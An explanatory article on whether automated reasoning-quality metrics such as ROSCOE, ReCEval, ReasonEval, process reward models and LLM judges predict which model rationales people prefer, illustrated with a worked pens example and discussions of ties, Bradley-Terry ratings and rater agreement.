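# Do automated reasoning-quality metrics predict which model rationales people prefer?

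## What would it mean for a quality score to predict which rationale people prefer?

A large language model can write out reasoning to support its answer, usually in steps. Researchers call this text a rationale. It may be two lines under a sum or a reasoning trace, the long working text that a reasoning model produces before its final response. Models that write out their steps get more hard questions right. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, point out that the steps also help people understand how the model reached its conclusion. This only works if the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and an unfaithful rationale can still read very well.

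The simplest way to grade reasoning is to check only the final answer, but this misses flaws in the steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which 51.8% of the solutions with a right answer had at least one wrong step. So researchers have built quality metrics, which are automatic procedures that score a rationale on one or more attributes. These attributes include step correctness (whether each step is true and follows from what precedes it), coherence (whether the steps connect in order without gaps or contradictions), and redundancy (whether the rationale repeats earlier steps or includes content the answer does not need). Some metrics apply fixed rules, and others use a second language model as the grader.

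People usually read two rationales for the same question and pick one. Developers use these choices, known as human preferences, to rank and train models. Collecting them takes time and money, so a score that reliably predicted them would be a cheap substitute.

Suppose three pens cost $2 and the question is how much twelve cost. Rationale A reads, in full, "12 pens are 4 groups of 3; 4 × 2 = 8." Rationale B restates the question, says that a pen costs exactly $0.67, multiplies by twelve to get $8.04, rounds that to $8 and repeats its conclusion.

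Both rationales arrive at $8, so checking the answer cannot separate them. A metric for step correctness should rank A higher, because B rounds the price of a pen from two-thirds of a dollar to $0.67, and its final rounding only happens to undo that mistake. A redundancy metric should also rank A higher. Completeness is harder to judge, because A never states that each group of three costs $2, while B shows a unit price and every operation.

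A rater who checks the arithmetic will probably choose A. One who skims, or who learned at school to find the price of one item first, might well choose B, which looks like careful work. A third might call it a tie. A metric can therefore score the reasoning correctly and still fail to predict which rationale a rater prefers.

### Four things to ask of a reader

Research on rationales uses four kinds of human data, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

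A rater can mark errors, underlining "exactly $0.67" and perhaps the rounding in B, and nothing in A. This is the most factual of the four tasks, but it still involves some judgement. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a set of science explanations containing the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one research group labelled necessary and another labelled unnecessary. They call judgements of coherence inherently subjective.

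A rater can also score rationales on an attribute, for example giving A 0.9 for conciseness and B 0.3. Li and colleagues define twelve attributes, and three of the authors scored a sample of rationales on each, from 0 to 1. Their list separates correctness from plausibility, which is how believable a rationale sounds whether or not it is true, so B could score low on correctness but high on plausibility.

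A rater choosing between two rationales weighs all of this at once and never states the weights. A vote for B doesn't show whether the rater missed the false price, saw it and didn't care, or liked the extra working enough to forgive it.

A rationale can also be judged by what it helps a person do, such as catch a planted mistake, decide whether to trust the answer, or work out the cost of fifteen pens unaided. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured preference separately from error-finding and trust. The formats that participants preferred were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

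Some studies mix the designs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, showed annotators two proofs of the same result and asked which was more concise, or which relied less on heavy calculation. The annotators were choosing between proofs, but on a named attribute. A person who agrees that A is the more concise answer about the pens may still prefer B.

### From votes to probabilities

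This research often uses two collections of votes, both from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including mathematics and reasoning. For the original study, 58 raters, most of them graduate students, compared answers from six models and cast about 3,000 votes. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, read both replies, and vote before learning which models wrote them. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Neither collection is mainly about rationales. Much of the material is creative writing, role play and general knowledge, so researchers who want rationales have to filter for them.

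Different people vote differently on the same pair, so a prediction about preference is properly a probability. The usual way to write it down is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each rationale a hidden rating r and sets

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A has a rating of 1.5 and B a rating of 0.8. The difference is 0.7 and exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, so P is about 1/1.50, or 0.67, and two raters in three should choose A. P depends only on the difference between the ratings, so equal ratings always give 0.5 and a gap of 2 always gives 0.88. The model also assumes that odds multiply, which may not hold for real choices. If A beats B two times in three (odds of 2:1), and B beats a third rationale, C, two times in three, then under the model A must beat C four times in five (4:1).

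In Chatbot Arena, each rating belongs to a model rather than a single text and accumulates over votes on many questions. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the update rule. After each vote, the winner's rating rises by a small constant times (1 − P), where P is the probability the rating model had given to that win, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. An upset therefore moves the ratings much more than an expected win does. Petrov and colleagues fit the same rating model to comparisons by an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare texts), adding a constant for the judge's tendency to favour whichever text comes first. On their scale, a 242-point gap corresponds to winning 65% of comparisons and an 1,800-point gap to winning 99%.

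A quality metric yields no such probability by itself. To test it in these terms, one can put its scores s in place of the ratings, with a multiplier k fitted to the votes:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(sA − sB)))

If k is near zero, the score carries almost no information about which rationale raters choose, at least in this form. If k is negative, raters tend to choose the rationale with the worse score. This is a real possibility for most attributes. For example, a conciseness score would have a negative k for any group of raters who prefer long answers.

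### Pairwise accuracy, and what to do with ties

Pairwise accuracy is a simpler measure that doesn't use probabilities. It is the share of pairs in which raters chose the rationale with the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores the size of the score difference, so if raters prefer A, scoring B slightly higher counts as the same error as scoring B much higher.

Ties complicate matters because raters often decline to choose. Tang and colleagues counted roughly 30–40% ties in three datasets of arena votes. How close the two models' ratings were had almost no bearing on how often people called a tie, which suggests that ties don't simply mean the models were equally good. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the questions GPT-4.1 had graded as easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on those it had graded as most objective. The pens question is both easy and objective, so raters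 could plausibly call a tie even though only one of the rationales contains a false statement.

An evaluator can drop tied pairs, give half credit for them, or treat a tie as a third outcome that the metric has to predict. This choice can reverse which of two metrics scores higher. In *Ties Matter*, a study of metrics for machine translation, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) give an example with six texts that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Six of the fifteen possible pairs are ties. Metric M assigns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets every tie right and the last pair wrong. Metric N assigns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which has no ties. If the evaluator drops the tied pairs, N gets all nine remaining pairs right and M gets eight. If the evaluator counts ties as a third outcome, M gets fourteen of fifteen right (93%) and N gets nine (60%).

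Their proposal is to count everything:

accuracy = (pairs ordered correctly + pairs tied in both sets of scores) / all pairs

A metric that returns long decimals almost never produces an exact tie, so it would be marked wrong on nearly every pair that people rated as a tie. Deutsch and his co-authors therefore use tie calibration, which treats small score differences as ties and chooses the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. Tang and colleagues similarly treat a Bradley-Terry prediction as a draw when the two win probabilities lie within a margin. They tune the margin on the first 5% of the votes and test on the rest, which is safer because tuning it on the test data would overstate the metric's accuracy.

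Accuracy figures with and without ties therefore can't be compared directly. Guessing gets about 33% with three possible outcomes and 50% with two, so a score of 66% is about 33 points above guessing when ties are included but only 16 points above it when they aren't.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Even a perfect metric will miss some votes, because raters disagree with one another. The size of the limit follows from a short calculation.

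Suppose that two raters, working independently and with no ties allowed, choose the same rationale in 66% of pairs. Suppose also that for each pair there is a majority view among raters at large, and that any one rater matches it with probability q. Two raters agree when both match the majority view or both miss it, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.66

which gives q ≈ 0.78. A metric that picked the majority view on every single pair would agree with one rater's vote 78% of the time, and no metric can be expected to do better. A good but imperfect metric, one that finds the majority view on 90% of pairs, would come out at 73%. On a scale from 50 to 100 that looks mediocre. Against a ceiling of 78 it is rather good.

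The calculation assumes two options, independent raters, a metric whose mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, and the same q on every pair. The constant q affects the result most and is the least believable assumption. If raters were instead unanimous on 32% of pairs and evenly split on the other 68%, two raters would still agree 66% of the time (0.32 plus half of 0.68). But the best possible metric would also get 66%, because nothing beats chance on an evenly split pair. Any mixture of these two cases puts the ceiling between 66% and 78%, so assuming a constant q gives the highest estimate.

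Which end of the range is closer to the truth depends on why people disagree. If they disagree out of carelessness, more votes help. With q at 0.78 on every pair, scoring the metric against the majority vote of three raters raises the ceiling to about 88%. If they disagree because they want different things, adding votes won't resolve a pair on which people are evenly split.

There is some evidence for both. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgement when they had disagreed with it, and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters were willing to change their vote in 34% of these cases, which suggests that many votes are loosely held, or that people defer to a confident explanation. As for real differences between raters, Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may want the most compressed argument because she can supply the missing steps herself, while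 a novice needs to see them. So a bookkeeper and a ten-year-old could disagree about the pens without either being careless.

### How often raters agree

The best-known figures for agreement between human raters come from the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, and they are now dated. Two raters gave the same verdict on 63% of first-turn comparisons and 67% of second-turn comparisons when ties counted as a verdict. Among votes that named a winner, agreement was 81% and 82%. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, so many of the pairs were unevenly matched.

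The same paper explains why agreement between two people is too low a bar for a judge or a metric. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that answers A matches two of the three raters. The proper upper bound is how often a rater matches the majority. On MT-Bench, the measured rate was 90% in the first turn and 91% in the second, excluding ties, while the formula above gives 89% and 90%. The measured rates are somewhat too high if each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, avoids this problem by comparing each of five raters with the majority of the other four, and gets 74.1%.

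*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and the paper treats that rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.68%, about 6 points below that bound. But 71.4% is the ceiling only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. If they favour the more popular report at the same rate on every pair, the ceiling is 83%, and it is higher still if each test label combines several votes. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which assumption holds, so the model could be about 6 or about 17 points below the ceiling.

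For reasoning text, the 2026 figures for agreement between raters vary with the attribute being compared. Petrov and colleagues had pairs of proofs annotated twice, by members of their own team and by an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Identical verdicts counted as full agreement, and a preference paired with "no preference" counted as half. Agreement was 84.8% on which proof needed less computation, 80.7% on which was easier to follow and 83.0% on which was more elegant. On conciseness it was 58.2%, when random answers would score 50% or slightly more. The annotators explained that the proofs were wordy in different ways, so the verdict depended on which superfluous part they noticed. Only about sixty pairs per attribute had two annotations, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap for conciseness is large. It also makes a redundancy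 metric hard to validate against human opinion, since the annotators hardly agreed on which proofs were more concise.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports stronger agreement. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie, and all three chose the same label for 70 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.77 for each pair of annotators. The paper concludes that the comparison can be decided objectively and is not a matter of taste. That holds for this task, in which annotators followed a protocol with four named criteria. People who simply pick the rationale they like would probably agree less, because they have no such protocol.

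Agreement also depends on who votes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, re-analysed the MT-Bench votes together with MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every item. The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. To keep that noise out of the comparison between groups, Jha used only items on which the members of each group agreed with one another. Experts and crowdworkers still named opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts reached different verdicts on 30.5% of such items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. On MultiPref, disagreement between groups was about as common when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. The "majority view" in the calculation of q is therefore the view of a particular group,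 and a metric's accuracy can change with the group even if the rationales stay the same.

Most of this disappears in averages. When Jha ranked the six models in each collection, the order was the same whichever group supplied the votes, because individual reversals largely cancelled out. However, Jha estimates that with ten models, at least one would change places 86% of the time. A metric could likewise rank models as people do and still be poor at predicting which of two rationales a given person will choose.

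## How do automated metrics score a rationale?

Researchers define good reasoning in many ways and often use the same word for different definitions. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the definitions into four criteria for judging a single step: factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is factual if it agrees with the question and any documents supplied with the question. It is valid if it contains no error of inference. In everyday and factual reasoning, this usually means that earlier steps entail it, or at least don't contradict it. In mathematics, it means the calculation is right. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference with the false claim that Einstein died in 1965. The claim is not factual if the source text gives the year as 1955, and it is invalid if earlier steps establish only that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, since those premises imply 1955.

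A step is coherent if the steps before it supply what it relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. An incoherent step can still be valid, since the addition may be correct and a reader may be able to fill the gap. In the pens example, rationale A's "4 × 2 = 8" has this kind of gap because the rationale doesn't give the price of a group.

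Utility is how much a step helps in reaching the right answer. One way to measure it is to check the step against a known solution. Another is to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which is easy to automate because it requires only the answer. But a false step can score well on this estimate. Rationale B's price of a pen would, because rounding at the end still gives $8.

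### Similarity and contradiction: ROSCOE

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced 18 scores for rationales, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Most rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A good embedding model produces similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of two embeddings measures their similarity, from 1 if they point the same way, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if they point in opposite directions.

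ROSCOE compares each step h of the rationale with every sentence s of the problem, keeps the closest match and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

alignment of step i = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the mean of these alignments over all steps. The name is misleading because the score measures how closely the rationale follows the problem text, not how the model reached its answer.

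In the pens example, suppose A has two steps, with best cosines of 0.50 and 0.20. (These numbers, and all the scores for A and B that follow, are invented for illustration.) The steps' alignments are 0.75 and 0.60, so A's Faithfulness-Step is about 0.68. B has five steps. The first restates the question, so it might have a cosine of 0.96 and an alignment of 0.98, the highest of the five. If the other steps align at 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.80, B's mean is about 0.82, which is higher than A's.

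Repetition-Step uses the same embeddings to compare each step with all the earlier ones. It depends only on the most similar pair:

Repetition-Step = [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2

B states its conclusion twice, so its closest pair of steps might have a cosine of 0.90, which would give it a score of 0.05. If A's two steps have a cosine of 0.30, A scores 0.35. Although the scale goes up to 1, a rationale whose steps had nothing in common would score only 0.5, so the score is useful for comparing rationales but means little by itself.

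Other scores in the suite look for contradictions. They use an entailment model, a classifier that reads two sentences and estimates the probability that one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Self-Consistency takes the pair of steps most likely to conflict:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ contradicts hⱼ)

A companion score compares every step with every sentence of the problem in the same way. Both scores use the worst case because a single contradiction can invalidate an argument. In B, the classifier might flag "$8.04" followed by "$8", although the real mistake is the price of a pen. The problem doesn't give the price of one pen, so a reader has to do the division to notice that "exactly $0.67" is wrong.

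ROSCOE also measures how natural the text is, using GPT-2 Large. It divides 1 by the model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, so higher scores are better. A perplexity of 25 gives a score of 0.04. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each successive word or piece of a word. Predictable wording scores well whether or not it is true, so B's ordinary textbook sentences could easily score higher than A's terse arithmetic.

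Unlike the scores so far, which are reference-free, ROSCOE's Redundancy score needs a model solution written by a person. It matches each step to the closest step of this reference solution and takes the lowest alignment, so one step with no counterpart lowers the whole rationale's score. Similarity to the problem can't detect redundancy, because B's restatement matches the problem almost perfectly but contributes nothing. But if the reference counts groups of three, a correct solution that calculates the price of one pen as a fraction will look redundant.

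Similarity scores are weakest at detecting arithmetic mistakes. "4 × 2 = 8" and "4 × 2 = 9" differ by one character, so a general-purpose embedding model will place them close together. Golovneva and colleagues therefore trained their embedding model further on correct solutions and deliberately corrupted ones, then tested it on one-step arithmetic problems with planted mistakes. For the group of scores that includes Repetition-Step, the highest correlation with the mistakes rose from under 0.3 to 0.86. They suggest that the model had learned these particular patterns of mistake in training, so the higher correlation may not mean that it can check arithmetic.

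The scores also vary between datasets. For one metric, a cut-off that separated clean rationales from repetitive ones in a deductive-reasoning dataset would have flagged almost every rationale in a commonsense dataset, including the clean ones.

### Claims inside a step: ReCEval

ROSCOE treats a step as a unit, but a step often contains its own premises and conclusion. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) quotes a model that, given that the moon is a kind of moon and the earth is a kind of planet, concludes that both are planets. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

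ReCEval splits each step into claims with a semantic role labeller, a tool that finds who did what to whom in a sentence. It marks one claim as the conclusion and the rest as premises. To check correctness, it uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. This is stricter than ROSCOE's test, because a conclusion that is only compatible with its premises gets a low score. ReCEval also compares the conclusion with the problem and each earlier conclusion, and subtracts the highest probability of contradiction from 1. A looser version of the entailment test measures how easily a language model can generate the conclusion from the premises, which allows for the steps people leave out when they write informally.

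ReCEval's other property is informativeness, which it measures as information gain:

gain of step i = log p(answer | steps up to i) − log p(answer | steps before i)

Here p is the probability that a trained language model assigns to the rationale's final answer. If a step raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 and B then repeats its conclusion, the probability barely changes, so the gain is near zero. ReCEval can therefore detect redundancy without a reference solution.

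However, the metric measures the gain towards the answer the rationale gives, which may be wrong. A false step that strongly supports a false answer counts as informative. B's false price also counts as informative if it makes $8 easier to predict.

ReCEval scores a rationale by its worst step, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. This works less well for informativeness than for correctness. Among the human-written rationales that Prasad and colleagues examined, 72.7% had a positive gain at every step, compared with at most 38.6% of rationales with a planted repetition or irrelevance. The measure clearly separates the two groups, but more than a quarter of the good rationales had at least one step without a positive gain. A step that sets up a later one may contribute nothing until that later step appears.

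ReCEval is also a poor fit for the pens example. It was not designed for arithmetic errors, and the paper suggests that a calculator would handle them better. Its labeller needs a subject, verb and object, which "4 × 2 = 8" does not have. The method also assumes that the problem or the earlier steps contain all the knowledge a step needs, so a sound inference from unstated common knowledge may look unsupported.

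### Classifying each step: ReasonEval and process reward models

A different approach is to show a language model many steps that people have labelled and train it to label new ones. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built ReasonEval this way. It gives each step a probability of being positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (incorrect). Two scores follow from these:

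validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

A wrong step that is also useless counts as negative, so it lowers validity and leaves redundancy alone. For the two answers about the pens, the probabilities might look like this:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 12 pens are 4 groups of 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
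| A2: 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| B1: restates the question | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| B2: a pen costs exactly $0.67 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B3: 12 × 0.67 = 8.04 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B4: rounds to $8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| B5: repeats the conclusion | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

ReasonEval scores a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps. A gets 0.92 for validity and 0.06 for redundancy, while B gets 0.25 and 0.88. B's validity score comes from the step with the false price, and its redundancy score comes from the step that restates the question. Xia and colleagues saw the same effect in Abel, a family of mathematical models that usually scored higher on redundancy than other models because its solutions tended to open by restating the problem.

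ReasonEval was trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to competition problems. OpenAI recruited people to label the steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) because it had no simple way to automate the checking. The dataset's main purpose was to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that takes a rationale of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. In the usual training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, each step has a label of +1, 0 or −1 at its end, and the model learns to predict the label at that point.

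Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically with a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by repeated sampling. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) label a step by having a language model finish the solution from that step eight times and counting how many attempts reach the known answer. A soft label is the share of attempts that succeed, while a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

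For example, if five of eight attempts to continue from B's claim that a pen costs exactly $0.67 stop at $8.04 and three round to $8, the soft label is 0.375, while the hard label marks the false price as correct. The procedure estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which Lee and Hockenmaier class as utility, but developers use the result as if it measured validity. Zhang and colleagues argue that this confusion is why models trained on Monte Carlo labels are worse at finding errors. To fix this, they also have an LLM judge check the steps, and they keep a solution only if both methods locate the error at the same step. About 40% of their data passed this filter.

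### From step scores to one score

A process reward model scores each step of a rationale, so comparing two rationales requires combining each one's step scores into a single number. The rule for combining them can affect which rationale ranks higher. The table gives invented step scores for three rationales.

| Rationale | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Geometric mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
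| X | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.33 | **0.84** | 0.80 | **0.95** |
| Y | eight steps at 0.82 | **0.82** | 0.20 | 0.82 | **0.82** | 0.82 |
| Z | two steps at 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.42** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Y wins on the minimum, Z on the product and X on the mean, although the step scores never change.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that all the steps are correct. But the product penalises long rationales heavily. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, which is lower than Z's score for two doubtful steps. The product also makes sense only for scores that behave like probabilities, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses it for models trained as yes-or-no classifiers and uses the minimum for models whose scores can be any real number.

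The arithmetic mean, which *TrajSelector* (2025) uses, has the opposite fault, because padding hides errors. If X added five more correct steps at 0.95, its mean would rise from 0.84 to about 0.90 even though the bad step remained. The geometric mean corrects the product for length and remains sensitive to a single low score. *Grounding the Score* (2026) used it to score solutions to visual problems and found it best or nearly best at picking one of eight candidates. The alternatives included a streak score, which gives extra credit for unbroken runs of correct steps.

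Using only the last step's score suits models trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each step's score already estimates the chance of a right answer given everything written so far. Multiplying these scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

Xia and colleagues tested the rules on solutions that all reached the right answer, about half of which contained a wrong step. They concluded that the minimum beats both kinds of mean by a large margin for validity. Their appendix compares the rules by AUC, the chance that a sound solution outscores a flawed one, but it supports this conclusion only weakly. All seven figures for the minimum are identical to the paper's results for a different task, locating the wrong step, and all seven for the arithmetic mean are identical to those for a different validity formula.

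The paper gives whole-solution figures for the minimum in its main results and for the geometric mean in its appendix. The minimum is 6 points higher with the weakest evaluator (79.5 against 73.5), but only half a point higher with the largest (90.8 against 90.3) and slightly lower with one other (87.5 against 87.9). For redundancy, both means did slightly better than the maximum.

Other comparisons also find small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last-step rule with the product when using its model to pick the best of eight solutions. Average accuracy differed by 0.1 points with one language model, 1.0 with another and 0 with a third. However, this test counts only whether the chosen solution has the right answer, so changing the rule can greatly affect which rationale is picked but hardly change the accuracy.

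### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs no special training, only instructions, and so the wording of the instructions defines the metric. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, began with a plain prompt. It gives GPT-4 a question, a model's response and one worked example of the format, and asks for an overall quality score from 1 to 5. They then added instructions based on three techniques from Socratic teaching:

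- Definition: take both the explanation and the answer into account.
- Maieutics: write an analysis of the response before scoring it.
- Dialectic: write your own answer to the question before scoring the response.

The full version combines all three. GPT-4 answers the question, analyses the response in light of its own answer, and then gives a score. Scores from this version followed human quality ratings more closely than scores from the plain prompt.

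The pen example illustrates why the order could matter. With the plain prompt, a judge might give the terse A a 3 and the thorough-looking B a 4. If it first solves the problem itself, as four groups at $2 each, it has a reason to check where B's $0.67 came from, and it might then give A a 4 and B a 3. But a judge that gets the problem wrong will compare a good rationale with its own wrong solution. And a single score from 1 to 5 doesn't show which step lowered it.

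Other prompts have the judge score each step. With the *PRMBench* (2025) prompt, the judge scores every step for validity and redundancy, both from −1 to +1, and is told to evaluate each step independently. That instruction doesn't specify how to score a step that follows correctly from a mistake. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) covers this case with an example in its prompt. A solution calculates 15% of 80 as 120 instead of 12, then states that the answer is 120. The example marks both steps as invalid, even though the second follows from the first.

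B raises the same problem. Multiplying 0.67 by 12 gives 8.04, but the step relies on the false price, so a judge could call it correct or count it as a second error. That decision can change the mean score a lot, but it makes little difference to the minimum, which the false price has already set.

Attributes with the same name can measure different things. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) reuses several of ROSCOE's attribute names in a judging prompt that scores rationales from 1 to 10. Its Faithfulness-Step compares the rationale with a reference solution, whereas ROSCOE's compares it with the problem and needs no reference.

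### Hiding the ending: CaSE

Most judges read the whole rationale before they score any of it. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, argue that this creates hindsight bias. Later steps can make an earlier one look more sensible than it was, or distract from its flaws. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), shows the judge only the question Q and the steps that came before:

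score of step k = Eval(step k | Q, steps 1 to k − 1)

A judge that sees all of B has the correct final answer, $8, in view and may treat the false price of $0.67 as harmless rounding. Under CaSE, the judge scores that price after seeing only the question and its restatement, so the final answer can't influence the score. CaSE requires a separate judgement for every step, so it takes more compute on long rationales.

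CaSE scores each step on two main attributes. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. A solution passes on an attribute only if every step does. This is the minimum rule again, with scores of 0 and 1. A would probably pass on relevance, and B would fail because it restates the question and repeats its conclusion. On coherence, a strict judge could fail A for not stating the price of a group and pass B because its steps lead smoothly from one to the next.

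Every step of a solution can be relevant and coherent even when the solution is wrong. Do and colleagues had mathematics teachers label solutions to school-level problems. Among solutions with at least one incorrect step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. Relevance and coherence evidently matter, but the steps still need to be checked for correctness.

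Hiding the rest of the rationale also makes relevance harder to judge, since the purpose of a step may become clear only later. In Do and colleagues' tests, hiding the later steps brought the judges' assessments closer to the teachers' mainly on correctness. Their assessments of relevance improved less, and some judges' did not improve at all.

### Where one step ends

Every method that scores individual steps must first split the rationale into steps, usually with a program that looks for line breaks, full stops or labels such as "Step 1". Lee and Hockenmaier point out that how a model lays out its reasoning depends on the examples it learned from, so the same rule can cut one model's reasoning into small pieces and leave another's in large blocks.

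Both answers about the pens are hard to split into steps automatically. A is one sentence with a semicolon in the middle. If the program splits at full stops, A has only one step, so Repetition-Step and Self-Consistency have no pair of steps to compare. A crude version of the same rule would also split B at the decimal point in "$0.67".

Prasad and colleagues measured how much step size matters by planting errors in rationales and dividing the rationales into steps of different sizes. For one kind of error, in which they swapped parts of a statement, ReCEval's correlation with the errors was 0.38 when each sentence was a step, 0.28 when each claim was a step, and 0.13 when the whole rationale was one step.

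Free prose is even harder to split into steps. A long reasoning trace may contain an attempt abandoned because of a mistake, followed by a new one. Under the minimum rule, the abandoned attempt sets the score even if everything after it is right. Under the product rule, every extra line break lowers the score unless the added step is rated a perfect 1. A language model can split the text by meaning instead, but its choices add another source of variation to the score.

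### The two answers side by side

With the invented numbers used so far, the three main families of metrics score the answers about the pens as follows.

| Family | Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (ROSCOE) | Faithfulness-Step | 0.68 | 0.82 | B |
| Similarity (ROSCOE) | Repetition-Step | 0.35 | 0.05 | A |
| Step classifier (ReasonEval) | Validity | 0.92 | 0.25 | A |
| Step classifier (ReasonEval) | Redundancy (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.88 | A |
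| LLM judge (SocREval) | Plain prompt, 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | B |
| LLM judge (SocREval) | Full prompt, 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | A |

Some of this disagreement would remain even if every metric worked perfectly, because B stays closer to the wording of the problem and A is less repetitive. Anyone who wants a single winner has to decide how much each attribute counts, and the formulas don't determine that. The disagreement over whether B's reasoning is sound would disappear, because whether a pen costs exactly $0.67 has a correct answer.

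For questions of this kind, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. These include verifying the arithmetic, running a formal proof through a proof checker, or repeating the actions that an AI agent says it took. Such checks are reliable but cover only the parts of a rationale that are stated in a form a program can test. A calculator would confirm that 12 × 0.67 = 8.04, the only calculation in B, but could not check the division that produced $0.67 because B never shows it.

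## Do the scores agree with people who mark errors in reasoning?

There is usually a right answer about whether a reasoning step contains a mistake, so quality metrics should agree more with people who mark errors than with people who pick a favourite rationale. The usual baseline is the 2022 validation of ROSCOE, the suite of similarity and contradiction scores. Golovneva and colleagues collected 965 rationales that GPT-3 models wrote for questions from five datasets. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DROP questions require counting or comparing things mentioned in a paragraph. e-SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. COSMOS and SemEval test common sense about everyday situations.

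Five expert annotators went through the rationales step by step and marked nine kinds of error, including missing steps, redundancy, faulty logic and wrong arithmetic. They also gave each rationale an overall rating from 1 to 5. This took about two and a half minutes per rationale. Golovneva and colleagues had struggled to get accurate labels from anonymous crowdworkers, even when paying more than $30 an hour.

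### How to read a Somers' D

The study measures agreement with Somers' D, a statistic that compares two rankings. With a yes-or-no error label, the calculation takes every possible pair of one rationale with the error and one without it:

D = (pairs in which the sound rationale scores higher − pairs in which the flawed one does) / all such pairs

Suppose three sound rationales score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two flawed ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one sound and one flawed rationale, the sound one scores higher in five and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so D is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Random scores give a D of about 0, and a metric that gets every pair backwards has a D of −1.

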